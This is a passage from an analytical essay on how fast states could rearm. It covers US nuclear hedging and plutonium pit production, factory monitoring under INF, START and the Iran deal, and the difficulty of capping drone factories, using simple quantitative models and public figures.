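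If both sides automate equally, the shorter gap weakens Schelling's point about long periods of coercion. If ordinary machine shops across South could also take over a damaged site's work, South's chain would be more like the one with duplicates. But the calculation assumed that sites fail independently, and one cyberattack might stop every plant running the same software.

If only North automates and can rebuild in three weeks while South still needs 438 days, South is exposed for 417 days. The years in which some countries have automated industry and others do not could therefore be the most dangerous. Governments might not know whether a rival had automated, since new software could shorten its production time without any visible construction. Kahn worried that a single experiment might be enough to create a lead in a technological race.

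Faster production strengthens Schelling's argument most when a state starts rearming in secret. If South could notice and decide in four days instead of 40, its exposure in the three-week race would fall from 44 days to 8, and North would have 11 weapons at the end instead of 55. Unless detection and decisions speed up by about that much and plants can survive an attack, automation makes the race more dangerous overall. States that must first produce fissile material would stay in something close to the slow race.

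Faster rearmament would also affect the remedy Schelling suggested. He thought rivals "might, just might" agree to a crash rearmament in which all sides built small deterrent forces under the inspection arrangements left over from disarmament. Automated plants could make it easier for all sides to build at the same pace, because a state that fell behind could catch up within days. But negotiators would have three weeks instead of a year to agree on numbers, so they would probably need to draft the terms in peacetime. Governments that had already drafted those terms might see little reason not to keep the small forces.

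## The case for a small arsenal backed by factories

A government that keeps a few well-protected weapons avoids the worst of the race Schelling described, because it can still retaliate if an enemy bombs its factories. The factories are then needed only to enlarge the arsenal if threats grow and to replace weapons that turn out to be faulty. Supporters of this middle position argue that a state with working factories can safely hold fewer weapons than one that could never make more.

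A simple model gives the size of the saving. Suppose a government wants to be able to add *H* warheads within *T* years of noticing a new threat. Its plants need *D* years to start up and then finish *r* warheads a year. If *T* is longer than *D*, the number of finished warheads it must keep in reserve is

$$S = H - r\,(T - D),$$

or zero if the plants can supply them all. Take a government that wants 1,000 extra warheads, has five years' warning and needs one year to start its plants. At 80 warheads a year the plants supply 320, so the reserve must hold 680. At 250 a year it needs no reserve. But if the government wants the warheads within a year, neither plant finishes any in time, and the reserve must hold all 1,000. Factories can stand in for stored warheads only if the threat grows slowly or the delay is very short.

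The United States has applied this reasoning for thirty years and has written more about it than any other nuclear power.

### Thirty years of posture reviews

In its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which an American administration sets out its nuclear policy, Bill Clinton's administration adopted a strategy it called "lead and hedge". The United States would lead by cutting its deployed warheads and hedge by keeping many of the removed ones in storage, with enough missiles and bombers to carry them again. Factories had little part in this plan.

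George W. Bush's administration gave factories a formal role in its review of December 2001, which described a "new triad" of strike forces, defences and a "responsive infrastructure" of laboratories and plants able to respond quickly to new threats. The administration also planned to cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, the range that the United States and Russia wrote into the Moscow Treaty the following year. Ford, then a US official, said in 2007 that the government was dismantling warheads faster but would keep some of those it had removed from deployment, in case relations worsened or a weapon developed a fault.

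The Energy and Defense Departments stated the trade most clearly in a joint paper of September 2008, which Ford quotes. Over time, the government would manage risk more through its ability to design and make weapons and less through stored ones. Since it could not yet make new warheads, it would keep a large reserve until the plants were ready. The Obama administration took the same view in its 2010 review. It expected to shed many of the warheads it kept in case of technical faults as it restored the plants.

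The emphasis changed under Donald Trump, whose administration proposed in its 2018 review making at least 80 plutonium pits a year at two sites. Congress then wrote that rate into the defence act for 2020, as Arms Control Today reported. The administration wanted the plants in case the world became more dangerous, and did not offer to cut the reserve in return. In 2022 Joe Biden's administration removed hedging against an uncertain future from the official roles of nuclear weapons, but it kept the reserve and promised a "production-based resilience program" so that the plants could adapt to new demands.

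### Reloading stored warheads

Putting stored warheads on existing missiles is much quicker than making new weapons. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that the United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads: roughly 1,370 on ballistic missiles, 300 at bomber bases at home and 100 tactical bombs in Europe. About 1,930 more are in storage, and the government plans to retire several hundred of those before 2030.

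Upload capacity is the number of stored warheads that could be added to existing missiles and bombers. The table draws on *The Aftermath*, an article by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that estimates the size of nuclear forces. The bomber row leaves out the 300 weapons already at bomber bases, which the group counts as deployed.

| US force | Warheads it could add | Time needed |
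|---|---|---|
| Bombers | up to about 500 | days or weeks to load weapons held at the bases, longer for those in central storage |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 | many months, as each boat returns to port in turn |
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | longer than the submarines, and several years to refill 50 empty silos |

Together these steps would add 1,300 to 1,400 warheads, about 70 per cent of the reserve, without building new ones. The submarines could in theory take 800 or 900, but commanders could not use a missile loaded with eight warheads for a smaller strike. Reopening the launch tubes that the Navy closed to comply with New START would take months or years, and Congress has provided $62 million towards the work.

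Making 1,300 new pits at 80 a year would take more than sixteen years. The United States could rearm faster by reusing some of the thousands of pits it has kept from dismantled warheads, but its plants would still have to make or refurbish the other parts. The reserve is therefore suited to a crisis that develops over months, while the planned factories would matter in a rivalry that lasts decades.

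The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could also add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double.

### The plants

The United States lost its main pit factory, Rocky Flats in Colorado, after an FBI raid in 1989. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, has since relied on Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. NNSA (2023) counted only about 30 stockpile-quality pits made there since 2000. Congress now requires capacity for 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 a year at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where NNSA is converting a building intended for another purpose.

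Congress also set quotas of 10 stockpile-quality pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. An NNSA spokesman told The Washington Times (2025) that whether the laboratory had met them was classified. It probably missed the 2024 quota, since Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives* dates the first stockpile-quality pit for the new W87-1 warhead to October 2024, after that fiscal year had ended. The laboratory's director nevertheless said it had exceeded all its objectives, without giving a number.

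The next table compares earlier plans with later ones. The first cost estimate for Savannah River comes from NNSA (2021), and the latest comes from Exchange Monitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). Most of the other later figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, as reported in Liang's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (2026).

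| Project | Earlier plan | Later plan |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 30 pits a year | 2026 | 2028 |
| Savannah River plant, opening date | 2032 | September 2035 |
| Savannah River plant, cost | $6.9–11.1 billion | $23.5 billion for the main building |
| Uranium plant in Tennessee, main building | $4.73 billion | $7.45 billion, about six years late |
| Lithium plant in Tennessee | $0.87–1.5 billion | $6 billion, about six years late |

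NNSA expects to finish the Savannah River plant 17 years after the 2018 proposal, even though it started with an existing building. GAO found in *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) that the combined delays on NNSA's major projects had grown from 9 years to 30 since 2023, and the cost overruns from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. It blamed management, suppliers and the price of inputs. The uranium and lithium plants matter too, because pits are little use without the other materials a warhead needs.

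The total cost is still unclear. In April 2026 Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the energy secretary, Chris Wright, when Congress would receive a complete life-cycle estimate for pit production. *Plutonium "pit" production now a $60 billion program* (2026), by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the programme, puts the cost at $60 billion, of which the government has already committed $20 billion. A country at war might build faster, but the reviews made cutting the reserve conditional on a peacetime plant, which the government does not have.

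### Faster design and AI

NNSA is now trying to go much faster. In a February 2026 memo, David Beck, its head of defence programmes, set a goal of 60 pits a year at Los Alamos by the end of 2028, with room to grow to 100. He also called for at least two new "Rapid Capability" weapons by then. In May, Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* that the administration had asked for more money for the Rapid Capability programme, which is meant to shorten warhead design and production.

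Officials' public targets are easier to reach than Beck's. In April, Wright told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production. His goals, according to Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*, were 100 pits during this administration and 80 a year by 2030. Making 100 pits between April 2026 and the end of 2028 would require an average of about 37 a year. In August, NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, repeated the target of 100 pits by December 2028 and said work was moving faster than anyone had thought possible, but Salem (2026), in *Williams*, noted that he gave no current rate or count. On 15 October, the Energy Department approved the budget for the main building at Savannah River and authorized full construction.

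In written answers to senators in October 2025, which The Washington Times (2025) summarized, Beck wrote that NNSA was using AI on all the warheads in the stockpile. He listed discovering materials, optimizing designs and advanced manufacturing as uses, and added that machine learning could help plan experiments, analyse their results and run facilities better. He expected AI to become "an indispensable tool". His answers reflected his hopes as a nominee as much as results, and he promised to evaluate the technology if the Senate confirmed him.

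The tasks he listed are mostly design and analysis, while GAO traced the delays at Los Alamos partly to trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. Software cannot supply gloveboxes, but it might speed up the design of the plants. NNSA approved the concept for Savannah River in 2021 and did not aim to finish 90 per cent of the design until 2026, so a tool that halved design time could have saved a couple of years. Construction, equipment supply and testing would take about as long as before unless automation also reached the building trades and suppliers.

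### Has capacity replaced warheads?

The United States has not yet replaced warheads with factories. Declassified government figures put its stockpile at 22,217 warheads in 1989, the year production at Rocky Flats stopped, and at 5,113 in 2009. It is now about 3,700. The government made these cuts while it could produce almost no plutonium pits, and it kept stored warheads as insurance. The end of the Cold War explains the cuts much better than confidence in its plants does.

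In at least one case, a stockpile even substituted for production. Warhead builders need "binary" alloy for the casing that encloses a weapon's main components. For twenty years they drew on a limited supply made long before, until NNSA qualified the Y-12 plant in Tennessee to resume production, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026).

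Ford claims more modestly that the prospect of production makes reductions easier to accept, and the record supports this somewhat better. In 2010 the Obama administration promised senators more money for the weapons plants while it sought their votes for New START. That promise probably helped to pass a treaty that cut deployed warheads, though the new plants came late and the reserve outlasted the treaty.

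The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the United States, Britain and France have since decided to enlarge their arsenals. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that the United States does not need new pits for the weapons it has. It cites JASON, a scientific panel that advises the government, which concluded in 2006 that most pits have a minimum life of more than 100 years. The pits in the stockpile are 37 to 48 years old, and JASON again found them ageing slowly in 2025. JASON did recommend restoring production as a safeguard against future ageing, so its findings support a modest plant better than a crash programme. Spaulding and Asplund conclude that a rush to make 80 pits a year, let alone 205, signals a return to competition.

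No nuclear power has fully adopted the middle position of a few dozen weapons and a fast factory. China comes closest, because for decades it kept a small arsenal and most of its warheads off their missiles. But its stockpile has since more than doubled in five years to an estimated 600 warheads, an average increase of more than 60 a year, according to RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). A bipartisan US commission responded as Schelling's critics of small arsenals would expect, concluding in 2023 that US forces were insufficient against Russia and China together and recommending a range of options for expansion.

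### How a reserve looks to rivals

A reserve that one government regards as insurance could look to another like preparation to break a limit. Moscow made a similar objection before the 2002 treaty, when Russian negotiators wanted the United States to destroy the warheads it removed and Washington insisted on storing them. New START also limited each side to 800 launchers, deployed or not, so that neither could expand quickly, but it did not limit stored warheads. There is less evidence that China sees the American reserve this way. Its officials refuse to negotiate because their arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and the reserve supports their argument, since it alone is three times the size of China's whole stockpile of about 620 warheads. That does not show that Beijing expects a breakout or that the reserve caused its build-up.

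Defenders of the hedge reply that it lets a government wait. In June 2024 a senior Biden official, Pranay Vaddi, warned that the United States might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years and had to be ready to do so if the president decided to. The nuclear strategy the administration published that year did not order an increase. Without stored warheads, the president might have had to decide sooner. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* argues that the treaty's expiry will not automatically lead to an American build-up or an arms race. Global Security Review's *No Treaty, No Panic* adds that the United States would be in third place in such a race, and that satellites and missile-test monitoring still reveal much about Russian forces.

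The record since 2011 partly supports them. Both countries had room on their missiles for hundreds more warheads, and the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits even after Moscow suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. It judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during 2024. But the treaty was in force throughout, and inspectors counted warheads on missiles for only the first nine years. Satellites can spot a new silo or a submarine in port, but they cannot easily show how many warheads a missile carries.

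Much faster factories would make the trade in the 2008 paper more attractive and harder to check. With a year's warning, a plant that needed one month to start and then finished 500 warheads a year could replace about 460 stored ones, while the plants planned today would replace none. A rival now has to estimate how many warheads are in a few guarded storage sites. It would then have to estimate how fast a plant could run, which depends on the plant's software, suppliers and material on hand.

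## The case for limiting factories as well as weapons

A treaty that caps weapons but leaves factories alone works only if a violator cannot build many extra weapons before its rivals respond. Suppose the violator's plants make *r* weapons a day, and its rivals take *t* days to detect the breach, decide what to do and start production of their own. The violator's unanswered lead is then

$$\text{lead} = r \times t.$$

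Once rivals build at the same rate, the lead stops growing but does not shrink. The cap holds if the lead is much smaller than the margin that would matter in a war.

A country that breaks a cap on nuclear warheads usually gains only a small lead. At 80 warheads a year, the rate that the US Congress requires, it would take about 19 years to double a stock of 1,550, the cap in New START. If a treaty capped attack drones at 100,000, a country whose factories could make 4 million a year could double its stock in about nine days. The 4 million figure is an assumption, though wartime governments have claimed rates that high.

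| Cap and output | Lead if rivals need 30 days | Lead if rivals need 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 warheads, 80 a year | 7 (0.4% of the cap) | 39 (2.5%) |
| 1,550 warheads, one a day | 30 (2%) | 180 (12%) |
| 100,000 drones, 4 million a year | 329,000 (329%) | 1.97 million (1,973%) |
| 100,000 drones, 200,000 a year | 16,000 (16%) | 99,000 (99%) |

The warhead rows assume that the cap covers every warhead a country owns, including the stored ones that New START left out.

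In the drone case, suppose a government could tolerate a lead of 10 per cent, or 10,000 drones, and needs 30 days to respond. At the assumed output, it would have to respond within about 22 hours, which no cabinet could manage. It could instead ask for a cap of 3.3 million drones, so that the lead gained in 30 days was again a tenth of the total, but a country would need most of a year to build that many, so the cap would hardly restrain anyone. The remaining option is to limit output to about 122,000 drones a year, 3 per cent of what the factories could make.

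Drones also differ from warheads because armies use them up. An army that launched 10,000 a day would empty a stock of 100,000 in ten days, and after that its strength would depend on its factories. A cap on the stock would therefore limit the first days of a war much more than the rest. The raw lead also overstates the danger because a violator would need trained operators and launch sites for 329,000 extra drones.

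Small numbers also make caps less stable. Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in 1961 that low limits are more sensitive to cheating than high ones. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman reach the same conclusion about monitoring in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Inspectors can watch a technically proficient state less closely if it may keep a hundred nuclear weapons than if it may keep none, because cheating changes the balance of power less. Deep cuts and fast factories therefore compound each other, because cuts make a given lead matter more and faster output makes the lead larger.

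### Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany's arms industry along with its army. It capped the army at 100,000 men and set a limit for each weapon, including 288 field guns and howitzers. Only factories approved by the Allies could make arms, and all other arms works had to close within three months. Germany could not import weapons or make tanks or poison gas. An Allied control commission, which operated in Germany from 1920 until early 1927, inspected thousands of factories and supervised the destruction of millions of rifles and tens of thousands of guns.

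British officials thought this supervision had worked, since they worried in the 1920s about how they would observe German compliance once it ended. Coe and Vaynman write that France, which wanted strict treatment of Germany, also admitted that the inspections had been enough to verify compliance. But limits on factories inside Germany could not stop German firms and the army from moving some of the forbidden work abroad. Krupp worked through the Swedish gunmaker Bofors, a German-backed office in the Netherlands designed submarines, and the army trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union.

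The Versailles clauses probably delayed rearmament, since Germany still had a small army, no air force and no tank divisions in 1933. They did not prevent it once a German government decided to rearm and the Allies were unwilling to use force. The victors also imposed the terms on a defeated country, so the case is poor evidence of what equal powers would accept.

### The gate at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at each other's factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each could keep up to 30 inspectors, day and night, at one former missile plant on the other's territory. According to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), Soviet inspectors watched the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing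 II missile. American inspectors watched the machine-building plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, which had made the SS-20.

At Magna, the Soviet team worked in 24-hour shifts, observed or inspected every vehicle leaving the plant, and made random patrols around the perimeter, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The American inspectors at Votkinsk had a harder task because the plant still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted and that looked the same as the SS-20 from outside. The treaty therefore allowed them to install a large X-ray scanner, CargoScan, and infrared profilers for road and rail traffic, according to the same history.

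In March 1990 Secretary of State James Baker personally raised a dispute over the scanner. Officials believed this was the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The two governments then agreed on technical and operating changes that met Soviet concerns, and by the end of the month the scanner was imaging railcars as they left the plant (Federation of American Scientists).

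INF monitoring ended in May 2001, but Votkinsk also fell under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. START's inspectors counted new mobile missiles as they left the factory. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that mobile missiles are designed to be very hard to find in the field, so counting them at the gate gives some confidence that the other side is not trying to break out of the treaty. Brookings' *The End of START, the End Game of START's Follow-On* points out that mobility also makes the missiles hard to destroy in a first strike, which is good for nuclear stability. Counting them at the factory let both sides keep that benefit and still track the total.

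American monitors left a Russian missile plant on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) quoted a source who said Moscow insisted on having no such monitoring in the next treaty. New START dropped the monitoring and, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, only required each side to give notice within 48 hours when a missile or other limited item left a production plant.

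Neither treaty reduced the number of missiles Votkinsk could build. In the formula, the inspectors reduced *t* rather than *r*, because they could spot an extra missile almost as soon as the plant shipped it. This worked for more than two decades because the missiles were few and large and left through a known gate. Monitoring at Votkinsk would not have detected a secret second plant, which is one reason the treaties also allowed inspections at missile bases. A country with the imagined drone output would ship nearly 11,000 drones a day from perhaps hundreds of workshops, and a team of 30 could not X-ray them all.

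### The one-year margin in the Iran deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers limited production capacity directly. Its designers considered how long other governments would need to respond, and decided that Iran should need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, the United States estimated that Iran would need two to three months.

A rough calculation shows how limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium could lengthen the time a country needs to make material for a bomb. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment. Iran's first-generation centrifuges each did a little under one unit a year, so its 19,000 installed machines could have done the work in about three and a half months. The 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium with only 5,060,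 which would have taken about 13 months. Starting with partly enriched uranium shortens both times, because most of the work is in the early stages, so the agreement also capped that stock at 300 kilograms. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia. It also removed the core of its reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete, which closed off a route to plutonium.

Inspectors monitored the whole supply chain, including the enrichment plants, the workshops that made centrifuge rotors and the mills that processed uranium ore, so Iran would have needed a secret source of machines and ore to run a secret plant. A dispute over inspectors' access to an undeclared site could last up to 24 days. That is about 7 per cent of a one-year breakout time, but it is longer than the whole three-week schedule in the earlier examples, so the same procedure would be useless against industry that fast.

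The International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran kept within the main limits until 2019, the year after the United States withdrew. The deal shows that a state can accept detailed limits on its production capacity and that inspectors can check them. But the cap on centrifuges was due to lapse after ten years, and the one-year figure covered only the time needed to produce the nuclear material.

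### A ban on new fissile material

A fissile material cut-off treaty would go further than the Iran deal in one respect, because it would stop all production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons, including by states that already have the bomb. In the simple model from an earlier section, it would fix the ceiling *C*, so State A could never build more than ten weapons, however fast its workshops became.

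Coe and Vaynman explain why a ban on producing fissile material is easier to check than a ban on making the material into weapons. Reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants are large, few, slow and hard to disguise. Weapons assembly is small and quick, and a state can pass it off as conventional explosives testing at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit far more places and see more military secrets.

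The United Nations General Assembly called in 1993 for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed a negotiating mandate in 1995. The Conference has made no real progress since. It works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked talks for years because a ban on new production would leave India with the larger stock. A cut-off would restrain a state with little material but would hardly affect the United States, which has thousands of plutonium pits from dismantled warheads. Several nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, have stopped making material for weapons without a treaty, but they gave up little by doing so because they already had large stocks.

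### Factories with two uses

In all four cases, inspectors could find the equipment and, with some help, identify it. Political scientists who study dual-use technology say the difficulty of inspection depends both on whether an outsider can tell military from civilian use and on how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors who enter a plant that serves many purposes will learn about all of them.

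An enrichment plant for power stations looks much like one for bombs, but few other industries depend on enrichment. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so have less reason to attack. Shipyards, by contrast, have many uses, but a battleship under construction is hard to mistake for a freighter, so the interwar naval treaties needed no inspectors.

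Drones fail both tests, because the same factory, motor and circuit board can serve a farmer or an artillery unit, and an inspector who tours the plant also sees much of a country's electronics industry. Talks to limit them may fail as talks on anti-satellite weapons did. American and Soviet negotiators tried several times from 1978 to the late 1980s to limit those weapons. Any spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the necessary inspections might disclose too much.

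Interwar governments met the same problem with aircraft. The United States ruled out direct limits on military planes because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Britain had other reasons to dislike inspections, according to Coe and Vaynman. The Admiralty warned that they would expose stocks of war material that had fallen "to a dangerously low level", and ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A country may therefore resist inspections to hide weak factories, even if it is not cheating.

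Iraq after 1991 is a harsher example. To satisfy Washington, inspections would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him, at a time when the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspections even though he had stopped his weapons programmes by 1996. American officials took this as proof that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

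### How fast arming changes the monitoring

Coe and Vaynman put this dilemma into a model. In each period a state can pay a cost *k* to try to arm. It succeeds with probability *p*, and its rival then finds out. If it fails, monitoring reveals the attempt with probability *q*. Let *V* be the most that the rival can offer as a reward for keeping the deal, and *G* the gain from becoming newly armed instead of being caught and punished. Leaving aside a small discount for the future, the deal deters cheating if

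$$\big[p + q(1-p)\big]\,V \;\ge\; pG - k.$$

The left side is the chance of discovery times the reward the cheater would lose, and the right side is the expected gain from an attempt. With invented values of *V* = 1, *G* = 4 and *k* = 0.05, monitoring that catches 11 per cent of failed attempts is enough if an attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time in each period. If faster factories raise the chance of success to 20 per cent, monitoring must catch 69 per cent. More monitoring reveals more secrets, so a deal that was acceptable at 11 per cent might not be at 69 per cent.

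In the model, the two sides could also always find a deal, however fast one of them could arm, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming. The rival would see a breach at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, and until then both would save the cost of an arms race. On this argument, fast rearmament defeats arms limits only by requiring inspections that expose too much.

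That result assumes that the monitoring state loses nothing by signing. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm, but a state that scrapped its own weapons under the treaty could be less able to respond to a breach than one that had kept them. The result also requires near-perfect monitoring, and inspectors would have very little time to catch a plant that can switch products overnight. The model is stronger evidence that governments should invest in less revealing ways to inspect factories than it is that a drone treaty is within reach.

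The second round of INF talks is an encouraging precedent. Washington first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but realised it could not accept the same from Soviet inspectors. By 1987 the two sides had settled for monitoring one plant in each country and using a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that it could not hide enough to matter.

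### What could a treaty limit?

A general-purpose automated factory has no part that marks it as a weapons plant, so a treaty would have to target an input the factory needs to make weapons. Motors, batteries and chips are poor candidates because civilian buyers use them in huge numbers. Explosives look like a better candidate because an attack drone needs a charge and a detonator, and safety rules already require most governments to track who makes and stores explosives.

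The quantities involved would make explosives hard to limit, however. If each drone carried one kilogram, 4 million drones a year would need 4,000 tonnes. American mines and quarries alone use well over a million tonnes of industrial explosives a year, although most of this is a bulky mixture that performs badly in small charges. A treaty could target the stronger military explosives, which come from fewer plants, but armies also use those in artillery shells. A 155-millimetre shell holds roughly 7 to 11 kilograms, so a permitted stock of 100,000 shells would contain enough for at least 700,000 drones. A limit on explosives would therefore have to cover artillery too, and governments that rely on artillery would resist it.

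Limits on tooling would lengthen the delay before production starts. Suppose rivals notice a factory's conversion immediately and need 30 days to respond. If the conversion takes 25 days, as in the example of State B, the violator has only five days of unanswered production, or about 55,000 drones at the assumed rate. If new programs cut the conversion to one day, the violator has 29 days and can make about 318,000. A treaty might forbid factories to keep fixtures and tested programs for weapons, but a company could store the programs on a memory stick, and inspectors could never prove that it had not. Tooling limits are more promising where the process needs unusual equipment. Export controls already cover the large mixers used to make solid rocket propellant, and a plutonium workshop needs gloveboxes that a drone factory does not.

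Software could also help inspectors. Automated machines can record every program they run, and a device attached to them might check the record and report only whether a banned part appeared in it, as the sensor at Votkinsk did for banned missiles. Companies would keep their trade secrets, and inspectors would learn of a conversion within hours. But the owner of a machine controls it, and could disconnect the device or feed it a false record. The device would also have to recognise a weapon part by its shape, and most parts of a small attack drone are identical to those of a civilian one.

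The most direct limit would cap throughput, perhaps by counting machines or hours of operation. It would also cause the greatest economic loss, since the calculation above allowed only 3 per cent of the assumed output. A government might accept that loss at a plant that made only weapons, as Iran accepted a cut in its centrifuges, but not at factories that supplied its own economy. The 1946 plan for atomic energy would have spread plants evenly among nations instead of shrinking them. Doing the same with ordinary industry would mean redistributing much of the world's manufacturing.

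These difficulties are a reason to make treaties narrower. Limits on capacity look feasible for nuclear material and large missiles, which either require rare equipment to make or leave the factory through a few gates. For small drones, a government could hope to slow a rival's conversion of factories or notice it sooner, but it probably could not keep output low enough for a cap of 100,000 to have much effect.

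### Recent proposals and the case against them

Proposals for military AI have so far mostly dealt with how armed forces use it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines arms control for military AI as limits on its development and deployment, and argues that AI researchers should lead work on how to verify them. It also discusses an earlier proposal to ban autonomous weapons that act independently of humans and make other autonomous weapons more transparent. None of these measures would limit how many drones a country could build.

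Fujimoto and Benz themselves doubt that the time is right for formal limits, since governments are still working out what they want from military AI. They repeat three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison had identified: private companies lead AI development, AI needs less physical infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest confidence-building measures instead, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed ceilings. For example, governments could exchange information about their research on military systems.

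The point about infrastructure applies less to drone factories than to the models that might run them. Workshops, warehouses and power lines are visible, and a country that wanted to make millions of drones would need thousands of suppliers. Negotiators could begin by having countries declare which plants make military drones and roughly how many they make. A rival could compare those figures with trade data and satellite images, and would at least ask about a sudden change. Such declarations would not prevent a breakout, but they might reduce *t*.

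The pace of change is a more serious objection. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) warned that by the time negotiators agree on exactly what to ban, new evidence may have overturned the reason for banning it. He added that a single narrow limit tends to favour one side, while the biases in a larger package partly cancel out. A drone treaty would face both problems. Designs change within months, and a cap on drones alone would hurt a country with cheap electronics more than one with many missiles. Negotiators could cover drones and missiles in one agreement, but it would take longer to negotiate.

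The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Virginia think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. It also doubts that hostile governments would limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. If the institute is right about Washington's reluctance, better monitoring achieves little, because *t* includes the time leaders take to act. A thirty-day delay in deciding how to respond would harm a drone treaty as much as a thirty-day delay in detecting the violation.

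Baker's complaint about the Votkinsk scanner is a counterexample. He took up a narrow technical dispute himself, partly because the administration feared that conservative critics would use it against the new treaties it hoped to sign. But the dispute involved no extra missiles in the field, and he had weeks to settle it. To respond to a factory conversion in time, a government would have to decide beforehand what evidence would trigger its own production. That would speed up the response, but a false alarm could then start the race that Schelling feared.

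The institute's doubt about hostile governments is partly about timing. The Soviet Union rejected factory inspections for decades, then accepted them in the INF Treaty less than three years after Mikhail Gorbachev took office. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest can create the uncertainty that makes agreements possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored treaties, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive inspection. A limit on factories would need the second kind of agreement, and governments cannot choose when the opportunity for one will arise.

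States could also leave the factories alone and regulate what armies do with the weapons. A treaty might keep drone launchers a fixed distance from a border, or require notice before large exercises, and satellites or observers could check compliance without entering a plant. But rivals would learn of a violation only when the launchers moved, which might be a few hours before an attack.

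## How fast nuclear weapons could be rebuilt

Limits on nuclear production are possible because fissile material is rare and hard to make. For the same reason, a state that had to start without any would take a long time to rearm. It must obtain the material, shape it into metal parts, assemble those parts with the other components, and fit the weapon to an aircraft or missile. Some of this work can overlap, since engineers can prepare the non-nuclear parts while centrifuges are still enriching uranium. The delay before the first weapon is therefore roughly

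$$D = \max(M,\,P) + A,$$

where *M* is the time to obtain the material, *P* the time to prepare everything that can be done without it, and *A* the time to shape the material and assemble the weapon. If *M* is twelve months, *P* six and *A* one, the first weapon takes thirteen months. Cutting *P* to a week changes nothing. Cutting *M* to a week brings the weapon forward to month seven, and after that only a shorter *P* or *A* would help.

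Most analysts expect *M* to be the longest, because few countries can make fissile material. In *Fissile material stocks*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, counts fourteen countries with enrichment plants and five that separate plutonium from civilian reactor fuel. Outsiders can also watch material production more easily than the other stages, so published estimates cover *M* in much more detail than *P*.

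### The IAEA's yardsticks

The amounts used earlier for one weapon, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, are what the IAEA calls "significant quantities". The uranium figure counts only uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and for natural uranium it is 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The agency uses these figures, which allow for processing losses, to plan inspections.

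The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts.

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

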